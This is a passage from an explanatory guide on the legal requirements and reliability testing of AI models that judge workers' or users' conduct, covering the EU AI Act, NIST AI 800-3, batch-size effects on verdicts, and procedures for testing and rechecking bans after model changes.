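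The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. This would normally include a model that rates employees' messages for an appraisal, but the Act does not list ordinary content moderation as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A verdict that changes between identical requests seems hard to reconcile with consistent performance, but Article 15 gives no figure for how much variation is acceptable. Under Article 26, employers have to tell workers before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

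Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voices. This covers some tools for rating tone, but not those that analyze only text. The Act's high-risk duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those for employment to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

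NIST AI 800-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives voluntary guidance on statistical models for evaluating AI. It distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in one benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Generalizability theory makes a similar distinction between an observed score and the universe score. None of the three texts sets a numerical floor for the accuracy or repeatability of a verdict on someone's conduct.

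### Tests before launch and after each change

Before it sees any results, an operator should choose the reliability levels it will require and decide what it will do if the model fails to meet them. It should also write several versions of the prompt. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data.

The test items should include a random sample of the operator's own material, enough flagged items to reach the sample sizes above, and extra items from groups that models are known to misjudge, such as speakers who use reclaimed slurs. Human coders should label these items without seeing the model's verdicts. Krippendorff says the coders need to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results, and two may not be enough. A platform should therefore include coders from some of the communities it moderates.

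The test has to use the same configuration as the live service, including the number of comments in each request. Xie and Alanwar found that the majority verdict on a comment or student answer across 15 random batches still differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone in 8% to 18% of cases. An operator that tested single comments would therefore learn little about a service that sends 25 at a time. The operator should spread the reruns over several days, including busy hours, and include other acceptable prompts and models. It can then calculate the standard error at the cut-off as well as the reversal rate. It should also check whether scores vary with features that the rule does not mention, such as length or spelling.

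Some answers will be refusals or unreadable, and the operator should count them and ensure that none leads to a sanction by default. Kishore's checklist for researchers is a good basis for the operator's records: all prompt wordings, the model's version and dates of use, the temperature and other settings, the rules for reading the output, and the share of unusable answers. The operator should also keep the raw outputs, since someone who appeals months later may ask how the verdict was reached.

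Changing the model version, the prompt wording or the number of comments per request creates a new configuration, and the earlier results do not establish its reliability. Before switching, the operator should have people judge the items on which the old and new configurations disagree, then reset the cut-off and repeat the test for each use. Rescoring a fixed set of items every week can catch changes that a provider does not announce.

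When the model changes, the operator should recheck bans that are still in force. If the new version would no longer flag the conduct behind a ban, a person should review the case without the user having to ask. If the provider withdraws the old version before the operator can compare the two, the operator should stop using the model for bans and discipline until the new version has passed the full launch test.
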